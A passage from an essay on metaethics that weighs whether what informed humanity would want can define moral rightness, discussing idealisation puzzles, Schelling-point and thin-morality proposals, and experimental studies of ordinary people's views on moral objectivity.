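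Doris and his colleagues tentatively conclude that this difference could well survive ideal conditions, because neither side seems to be ignorant of any relevant fact. One doubt comes from the philosopher David Brink, who counts failing to reflect systematically on one's moral beliefs as a shortcoming in itself. Few people in either region had worked out a general theory of when violence is justified and tested it against cases. A Southerner who did so might notice that a reputation for revenge is little use to someone who owns no cattle, but he might also decide that honour is worth defending for its own sake.

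Philosophers have done more of this kind of reflection than most people, and some writers, such as Brian Leiter, have treated them as the best available test. Utilitarians and Kantians know each other's arguments and still disagree about what makes acts right. Parfit answered that it is too early to give up hope of agreement, because religion constrained moral inquiry for most of its history and secular moral philosophy is still young. It is hard to say how long the disagreement would have to last before it counted against him. Philosophers are also an unusual sample of humanity, and some have built careers on positions they would find awkward to abandon. Even if most of them came to accept the same argument about abortion, people outside philosophy might hear it and still want something else.

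None of this evidence tests what people would want under ideal conditions, because nobody has ever been in them. Philosophers also haven't agreed on what counts as a shortcoming in moral judgement. Many people think emotion distorts it, but someone who felt nothing about suffering might well judge worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that until philosophers agree on this, any confident estimate of how much disagreement is radical may be premature. The evidence therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that human beings would largely agree, but it gives the claim little support.

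### Which improved self?

The list of shortcomings matters for another reason. Different ways of improving the same person may lead to different wants.

Even adding facts raises a problem. In a reply to Smith, Frank Jackson describes a doctor, Jane, whose patient has a serious but not life-threatening disease. She has three drugs. Drug B will very probably cure him partly. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't find out which is which. In fact, A is the cure. If Jane knew all the relevant facts, she would want to give A, so on Smith's 1994 theory that is the right thing to do. Jackson disagrees, and thinks giving A would be immoral even though it would cure the patient.

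Smith distinguishes how desirable an outcome is from what is best given what the agent believes. Suppose that informed people would value a complete cure at 10, a partial cure at 7 and the patient's death at −100. Given Jane's even odds, drug A is worth

> 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45,

while drug B is worth about 7. The informed people supply the values and Jane supplies the odds. This gives the answer Jackson wants, but somebody had to decide that Jane should keep her ignorance while losing her other faults. Jackson also dislikes the compromise of saying that A is right in one sense and B in another, because people who argue about what Jane ought to do would then have nothing to disagree about.

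The order in which someone learns things could matter too. Suppose Bob believes that killing an embryo is wrong, that fertility clinics may discard spare embryos, and that discarding an embryo kills it. Once he notices the conflict, he gives up whichever belief he holds least firmly. If he has just spent a month with a couple whose daughter was born after fertility treatment, he may decide that killing an embryo isn't always wrong. If he has spent the month on a ward for very premature babies, he may turn against the clinics instead. The idealised Bob will have had both experiences, but the first may already have changed his mind, so he will see the second differently. We could ask what he would think if he had both at once, or average over all the possible orders, but these are further choices we would have to make.

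Wishes about oneself cause a similar problem. Yudkowsky's procedure makes people more like the people they wish they were. Fred hates Steve but hopes to stop hating anyone, so for him the procedure gives the answer most of us want. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, but he believes this is stealing, thinks himself wicked, and wishes he were the kind of boy who would turn Jim in. A procedure that ranked such wishes above people's other wants would favour Huck's worse side. More information would probably change his wish, because his belief that he is doing wrong depends on what adults have told him about slavery. But we are sure that Huck's wish needs correcting and Fred's doesn't, because we already think friendship is better than hatred.

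David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases value on people's responses should idealise those responses. We ask someone with a good watch for the time because a good watch is likely to be right. A realist can similarly say that we should listen to calm and informed people because they are more likely to see what is right. A defender of the group-preference view cannot say this, because on her view nothing is right or wrong until the idealisation has produced an answer.

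She has a good reply for cases like Harsanyi's Ron, who wants to get well and asks for the wrong medicine. The medical facts matter because Ron himself wants to get well. But idealisation also makes people more mature, more self-aware and sometimes more impartial, and it is harder to show that everyone's present aims call for all these changes, since a man who is proud of his temper, for example, may not want to be calm.

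The defender could let people choose the procedure. But if their present opinions decide, we have to treat those opinions as infallible, even though their other opinions can be mistaken. If their idealised opinions decide, we already need a procedure for idealising them. People's approval of a procedure they have been through isn't enough to justify it either, since a recruit who spends a year with a cult will usually think that the year helped him see the truth.

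A more modest answer is to accept some vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some men are bald. In the same way, torturing people for fun may be wrong because it would count as wrong under every procedure that anyone would seriously propose, while abortion may be a borderline case. This seems to be the best answer available to the view, but it means that some of the questions people argue about most have no answer. Choosing which procedures to take seriously is also still partly a value judgment, so the standard cannot come only from what people want.

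### Looking for a smaller agreement

If full agreement about what to want is unlikely, people might still agree about something less. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made a proposal of this kind in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (February 2026), using an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose you have to meet someone in Paris tomorrow but can't contact them to arrange a time or place. Many people would go to the Eiffel Tower at noon because they expect the other person to expect it. Critch imagines members of a vast range of civilisations playing a similar game. Someone asks each of them separately whether stealing is good or bad, and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. The answer they would give is the Schelling answer.

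Critch thinks the players would say that stealing is "bad". A civilisation needs some stable expectations about who controls what. It is easy to explain how stealing upsets those expectations, and hard to describe a successful civilisation whose members openly hold that stealing is good. The players would notice this difference, expect others to notice it, and so become more confident in the answer. He stresses that people may recognise the Schelling answer without endorsing it or living by it. He has known communities where most people were having premarital sex, but everybody would have guessed that the expected answer was "premarital sex is bad".

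The first reader to comment objected that the result depends on how the question is worded. A civilisation that robs its neighbours might find it unnatural to ask about "stealing" at all. If we ask separately about stealing from one's own group and from outsiders, its members could expect the answers "bad" and "good". Critch replied that groups are themselves members of larger systems, so theft between them does the same kind of damage on a larger scale. This is a fair point about groups that can harm each other or trade, but it is less convincing for an outsider too weak to do either. Wei Dai suggested that the choice of question may already reflect human concerns, since taking resources from each other might never come up as a moral issue in a civilisation whose members all served one central intelligence.

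The answer also depends on who is playing. One commenter, who had lived in Paris for most of his life, said he first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he put the question to Google's Gemini, the answer was the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French.

Critch says that "X is Schelling-good" doesn't mean "X is good", so his proposal can give only limited support to the group-preference view. His players converge on a guess, and they could all guess correctly while wanting quite different things, as the communities he describes did. He also expects the game to be harder when a question involves features of human biology, as abortion does.

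Another hope is that "good" is a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would form because it fits the world well. In *Dialogue* (2026), a participant called Davidad argues that recent AI language models have begun to grasp such a concept. His opponent denies that anyone has discovered one. Davidad thinks abortion has almost no moral weight in the first weeks and a great deal once the foetus could survive outside the womb. His opponent replies that many people see real weight in the first weeks, and that the ability to survive is a poor dividing line because most babies could not survive without their parents either. Davidad says he regained confidence in the idea of a natural abstraction partly by talking to the models. His opponent thinks that models give contradictory answers depending on how people ask, and tend to amplify something in the person asking. Even if several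 models agreed, that would be weak evidence about minds in general, because they would have learned from much the same human writing.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, think a morality that could please everyone "must necessarily be thin if it exists at all". They borrow the contrast between thick and thin moralities from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. A thick morality includes a culture's own customs and loyalties, and people feel breaches of its local parts as strongly as breaches of the parts they share with others. A person brought up in it can't easily tell the local parts from the shared ones. Even the aim of preventing AI from killing everybody, which looks as thin as an aim could be, becomes controversial once people have to decide how much to spend on it.

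In a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, religious fundamentalists and an atheist each consider how they would feel if the other side were about to build the first superintelligent machine. Both end up agreeing not to impose their own morality through it. Leibo and colleagues object that this treats humanity's moral disagreements as misunderstandings, or as failures to think for long enough. They would rather ask how people with different values manage to live together, and they answer that norms, courts and legislatures keep conflicts from escalating. Their paper *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) calls the assumption they reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compares moral progress to sewing a large patchwork quilt rather than to seeing some deep truth more clearly.

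This is a convincing description of how actual societies work, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky. He can agree that people as they are will never settle their differences by talking, because his claim was about what they would want if they knew and understood far more. Disagreement among people as they are is only indirect evidence about that. A defender of the group-preference view could also accept that there is only a thin core of agreement, and say that "right" and "wrong" apply only within it. Questions about slavery might well fall inside that core, and questions about abortion outside it.

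Bob and Sally could then let a court or a parliament decide about abortion, and both might accept the decision for the sake of peace. But if it went against Bob, he would probably still say that abortion is wrong, and he wouldn't mean that the decision had failed to keep the peace.

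## What people mean when they argue about right and wrong

What Bob would mean is partly a question about how people ordinarily use moral words, and several theories depend on the answer. Error theorists say that moral claims are untrue because people who make them claim an objectivity that nothing has. If people who call abortion wrong don't claim that objectivity, they aren't making that error. Relativism as a theory of moral language works only if people don't claim objectivity, or at least don't insist on it. The moral-debate objection also depends on usage. Moore thought it obvious that people like Bob and Sally contradict each other, but he didn't ask such people what they meant.

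Enoch and other realists argue that because morality seems objective to ordinary people, we should presume it is objective until somebody gives us a reason to think otherwise. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, call this the presumptive argument and note that even opponents of realism, including Mackie, have mostly accepted that they start at a disadvantage. For a long time neither side had much evidence about what ordinary people think.

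### Facts and opinions

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, morals, social conventions and matters of taste. The students marked how strongly they agreed with each one, and whether it was true, false or an opinion. The experimenters then picked five statements that each student felt strongly about, told the student that somebody else had disagreed, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was.

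An answer scored 3 if the student called the statement true or false and thought the other person was mistaken. It scored 1 if the student called the statement an opinion and thought nobody had to be mistaken. Any other combination scored 2. Facts averaged 2.91, moral statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34. In a second experiment, 76 students said whether there could be a correct answer about each statement, instead of calling it true, false or an opinion. Moral statements scored 2.60 and facts 2.70, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

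The averages put morality much closer to fact than to taste, but they conceal large differences between one moral statement and another.

| Subject of the statement | Called it an opinion (first experiment) | Said there could be no correct answer (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday | 39% | 17% |
| Racial discrimination | 46% | 21% |
| Assisted death | 90% | 83% |
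| Abortion | 92% | 78% |
| Driving on the left (a convention) | 12% | 17% |
| Human evolution (a fact) | 28% | 17% |

About nine in ten of these students called abortion a matter of opinion, which is a problem for philosophers such as Enoch who use it as an example of a dispute in which everyone feels that one side is right. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment treated all the moral statements on the list alike.

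What the students meant by "opinion" is less clear. Hardly any of them applied the word to the statement about driving on the left, although people plainly decided which side of the road to drive on. More than a quarter applied it to evolution. The students may have been using "opinion" partly for whatever people argue about. If so, the figures for abortion show only that they knew it was controversial.

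### Child-killers, warriors and pentagons

Most people in the northern hemisphere would say that anyone who calls January a summer month is mistaken, unless they were reminded that January falls in summer in Australia. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that moral judgements work the same way. Earlier researchers had asked about disagreements between people from the same society, and participants might assume that such people share a standard.

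In one study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two cases. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, one of the student's classmates thinks the act is wrong and another person thinks it is permissible. For some participants, the other person was Sam, an ordinary student who likes college football. For others it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial who cares nothing for love or friendship and mainly wants there to be more equilateral pentagons in the universe. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two people must be mistaken.

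The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. Students in Singapore showed the same pattern, as did 61 students who saw all three cases together and could easily have given matching answers if they had thought the differences were a mistake. Politeness about other cultures alone doesn't explain the results, because participants mostly agreed that somebody had to be wrong (5.5) when a Mamilon believed that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter or that pasta grows on trees. They agreed much less (3.3) when he saw nothing wrong with robbing the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday or breaking a promise to take a sick child to hospital.

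Participants may have sounded like relativists because of what they assumed the Mamilon or the Pentar thought was happening. If he took the stabbing for a ritual the victim had agreed to, or for the punishment of a criminal, he and the classmate were judging different acts and could both be correct. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, repeated the experiment with 615 American adults, asked them what they had assumed, and found support for this explanation. When the researchers rewrote the cases so that the alien clearly understood what had happened, most participants said that only one side could be correct.

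Sousa and colleagues conclude that people treat harmful acts as objectively wrong if they see them as unjust. This restores part of the traditional view, but it is least useful for the arguments Bob and Sally care about most, because part of their disagreement is whether abortion is unjust to anyone.

### Disagreeing when nobody need be mistaken

Moore's argument assumes that two people do not disagree if their claims can both be true. Horgan and Timmons need a similar assumption for Moral Twin Earth. Khoo and Knobe (2018) tested this assumption in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*. In their version of the knife case, someone says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim, who is listening, interrupts to say that Dylan did. In their second experiment, some of the 521 participants rated the claim that at least one of the two must be incorrect, and the others rated the claim that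 the two disagree.

| Jim's opponent | At least one must be incorrect | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| From Jim's own culture | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| From an Amazonian tribe | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An extraterrestrial | 4.2 | 5.8 |

As the opponent becomes stranger, people are less sure that either side is wrong, but almost as sure that the two sides disagree. In another experiment, people's ratings of these two claims differed when Jim and an alien argued about the stabbing, but not when they argued about Napoleon's helicopter.

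Khoo and Knobe explain this by what people do when they make a claim. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree although neither has said anything that could be false. Khoo and Knobe think that a speaker who makes a claim also proposes that everyone in the conversation accept something from now on. Two such proposals can conflict even if both claims are true. This is close to Stevenson's disagreement in attitude, and it gives relativists some support they had lacked. Their account also bears on Yudkowsky's view that a machine that wants only paperclips doesn't disagree with us about what is right. The Pentars are very similar to that machine but have a different goal, and most people seem willing to say that Jim disagrees with them.

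The evidence is weaker than it looks in two respects. Each participant answered only one of the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would say both that Jim and the alien disagree and that neither need be incorrect. The average answer, 4.2, is also just above the middle of the scale, and the answers were widely spread, so it may hide a division between people who firmly thought that somebody had to be incorrect and people who firmly thought the opposite. Sousa and colleagues' complaint applies here too, since people who have misunderstood each other can still be said to disagree. Khoo and Knobe have probably shown that philosophers cannot infer a contradiction just because people call something a disagreement, but they haven't shown that Bob and Sally, who share a culture, do not contradict each other.

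### Explaining the question first

All of these experiments assume that participants understand what the researchers are asking, which is doubtful. Someone who is told that Sam approves of killing an ugly child, and is asked whether Sam is mistaken, may simply condemn him, which answers a moral question rather than a metaethical one. Other participants may confuse being objective with being generally accepted. In later work, Goodwin and Darley found that people were more likely to treat a moral claim as objective if they heard that most others agreed with it. Agreement could be a sign of objectivity, as it often is in science, but some participants may not have distinguished the two. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) argue that most participants do not take the questions to be about metaethics, or at least not in the way the researchers intend, and that the existing measures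 are therefore unreliable.

Pölzler and Wright tried to remove these confusions by explaining the difference between moral and metaethical claims and then testing whether people had understood it. For example, they asked people to classify "Eating meat is morally wrong" and "Gaining moral knowledge requires careful rational reflection". Straight after the explanation, only 35 per cent of the students classified all fourteen sentences correctly at the first attempt, which suggests that people may have badly misread earlier questionnaires. Pölzler and Wright excluded 55 of the 172 participants for carelessness or poor understanding. The remaining 117 were students in Charleston and workers recruited online.

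Some questions were about morality in general. One asked whether morality is most like science or mathematics, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition or an exclamation such as "That sucks!" Nearly half chose social convention, and only a tenth chose science or mathematics. Other questions were about particular claims, such as that early abortion is impermissible or that Martin Luther King was a righteous man. Overall, 77 per cent of answers to the general questions and 89 per cent of answers to the particular ones were anti-realist. Half of the participants gave anti-realist answers to all or nearly all the questions, and none was a consistent realist. Participants most often said that moral truth depends on the beliefs of a culture or an individual. Very few thought that moral claims are meant to state facts but that no such facts exist.

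These results differ from earlier work partly because of how researchers count the answers. A person who thinks that each culture decides what is wrong will say that one person is mistaken when two people from the same culture disagree. Earlier researchers had counted that answer as a belief in objective truth. When Pölzler and Wright counted it the same way, the share of realist answers to the particular questions rose from 11 to 40 per cent.

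Their own method may be biased the other way, toward anti-realism. When they asked people to choose between six short statements of metaethical theories, 68 per cent chose an anti-realist one. But four of the six statements were anti-realist, so people choosing at random would have picked one 67 per cent of the time. The participants were not choosing at random, since 30 per cent picked non-cognitivism and 4 per cent error theory. The list of moral claims also contained nothing as extreme as murder or rape, and the lessons may have changed the opinions the study was meant to measure.

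The answers also left out the group-preference view, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in that view. Pölzler and Wright omitted theories that tie moral truth to people's responses in suitable conditions, because they did not expect them to be popular. Suppose someone thinks that slavery is wrong because everybody would oppose it if they really understood it. That person would have had to choose either a theory about what people *actually* believe or one on which nobody's wants matter.

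Another realist reply comes from David Brink, who wrote in 1989 that he was concerned with what moral thought and practice presuppose, and was not predicting "the likely results of a Gallup poll". A woman may tell a researcher that morality is up to each culture and later tell a man kicking his dog that he has no right to do it, without asking what culture he comes from. Error theorists can make the same reply, since the error they have in mind could lie in how people argue and not in what they say about arguing. The distinction is fair, but Pölzler and Wright answer that people who appeal to hidden presuppositions have offered little evidence for them, and that many people may have no definite view about objectivity until somebody makes them think about it.

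### Tolerance and other motives

People's answers may also depend on how they want others to see them. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Signaling (in)tolerance* that a person who calls a moral question relative signals that he can tolerate disagreement about it, and that one who calls it objective signals that he can't. In their experiments, people thought relativists were more tolerant, more empathic and better company than objectivists, but thought objectivists were more serious about morality. Participants changed their own metaethical answers when asked to reply in whatever way would make a particular person like them, but not when simply told that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate them.

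That last result doesn't show how often such motives affect people's answers when nobody has asked them to make a good impression. The theory would still explain some otherwise puzzling findings. If most people agree with you that robbery is wrong, you risk little by being intolerant of disagreement about it, whereas a student who calls abortion a matter of opinion may mainly want to stay on good terms with her room-mates.

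The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on relativism, as revised in 2026, concludes that people's views on whether morality is objective vary a good deal, both between people and between moral issues. It mentions evidence that people give more objectivist answers when they are competing than when they are cooperating, and that wanting to punish somebody makes them more objectivist. This is a problem for the view that people always claim objectivity when they talk about morality, and equally for the view that they never do. Error theorists could retreat to saying that people are in error whenever they do claim it, but they would then have to allow that other moral claims might be true.

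### Asking the philosophers

Philosophers are unlikely to misunderstand the question. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. They were much more inclined to realism than Pölzler and Wright's participants. Either studying the arguments tends to make people realists, or people who already think that moral questions have answers are more likely to become philosophers.

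A survey result like this is some evidence, as it would be in any field where people have studied the arguments carefully. But most philosophers don't specialise in metaethics, and opinion in the profession has moved before. Michael Smith wrote in 1994 that no view was dominant. Philosophers also disagree about which theories count as realist. Arbital classifies Yudkowsky's theory as realist, but Enoch would not. Two philosophers who both accepted that theory might therefore answer the survey differently, so we cannot tell from the results how many of the 62 per cent reject the group-preference view.

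### Deserving a name imperfectly

People use "right" in different ways, so usage may not settle whether what informed humanity would want comes close enough to what they mean by the word. Even if error theorists are correct that no fact gives people reasons to act regardless of what they want, some other fact might still play much of the role people expect rightness to play.

| What people seem to expect of rightness | Whether informed humanity's wants provide it |
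|---|---|
| A whole society can be mistaken about it. | Yes, because its present wants may be badly informed. |
| A pill that changed everyone's wants would not change it. | Yes, if "right" refers rigidly to what our actual minds would want. |
| People who argue about it are looking for the same answer. | Only as far as informed people would agree. |
| Informed humanity itself could be mistaken about it. | No. |
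| It gives a reason to someone who would not care about it even if he were informed. | No. |

David Lewis thought that deserving the name "value" is a matter of degree, and he was willing to give the name to something that deserves it imperfectly. There may be no fact about how well something must fit the name to deserve it. A philosopher who learns that nothing fits perfectly can announce that there are no values, or keep quiet for the sake of public safety. He can also say that the question of whether there are values is empty, and that people may speak strictly or loosely as they please. Or he can say calmly that value, like simultaneity, is not quite what some of us took it to be. Lewis thought the choice was mainly a matter of temperament, and he preferred the calmer responses.

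Whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on how the observer is moving. Before Einstein, people assumed it didn't. Physicists could have declared that no two distant events are ever simultaneous, but they kept the word and dropped the assumption. This worked well because people on Earth move so slowly relative to each other, compared with light, that they never notice a difference. We could likewise keep the word "wrong" and drop the assumption that it doesn't depend on whose standard is used, and this would cause little confusion if people's informed wants were nearly alike. If Bob's and Sally's informed wants are far apart, they are more like two astronauts passing each other at enormous speed, and they will be misled if they use "wrong" without saying whose standard they mean.

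Counting the rows in the table doesn't help, because error theorists think wrongness must give a reason even to people who don't care, just as witchcraft must involve magic. The experiments give some ground for doubting this, and "wrong" may imply such a reason only when some people use it. Someone who sincerely says that moral truth depends on her culture presumably doesn't expect it to bind a Pentar. But other people do seem to expect that, and many of Goodwin and Darley's students apparently switched between these views from one line of a questionnaire to the next.

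An error theorist and a defender of the group-preference view could therefore agree about every fact in the case. Suppose they both want slavery abolished and believe that informed humanity would oppose it, that this gives a reason only to people who care or would care if informed, and that nothing else gives the rest a reason. The defender says that slavery is wrong and that wrongness has less authority than people thought, while the error theorist says that nothing is wrong, strictly speaking, but that slavery has the property the defender calls wrongness. They may disagree only about which way of speaking is less misleading.

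Some error theorists and defenders of the definition disagree about more than words. The error theorist might think that humanity's informed wants are too chaotic to define anything, and the defender might insist that people have meant informed wants all along, which the experiments don't support. The choice of words also matters, because listeners draw conclusions from it. "Slavery isn't wrong" sounds like permission. Saying that slavery is wrong seems to imply that there is something to say to a slave owner who knows all the facts and doesn't care. But an error theorist and a defender who differ only in their choice of words would have exactly the same reasons to give him for freeing his slaves.
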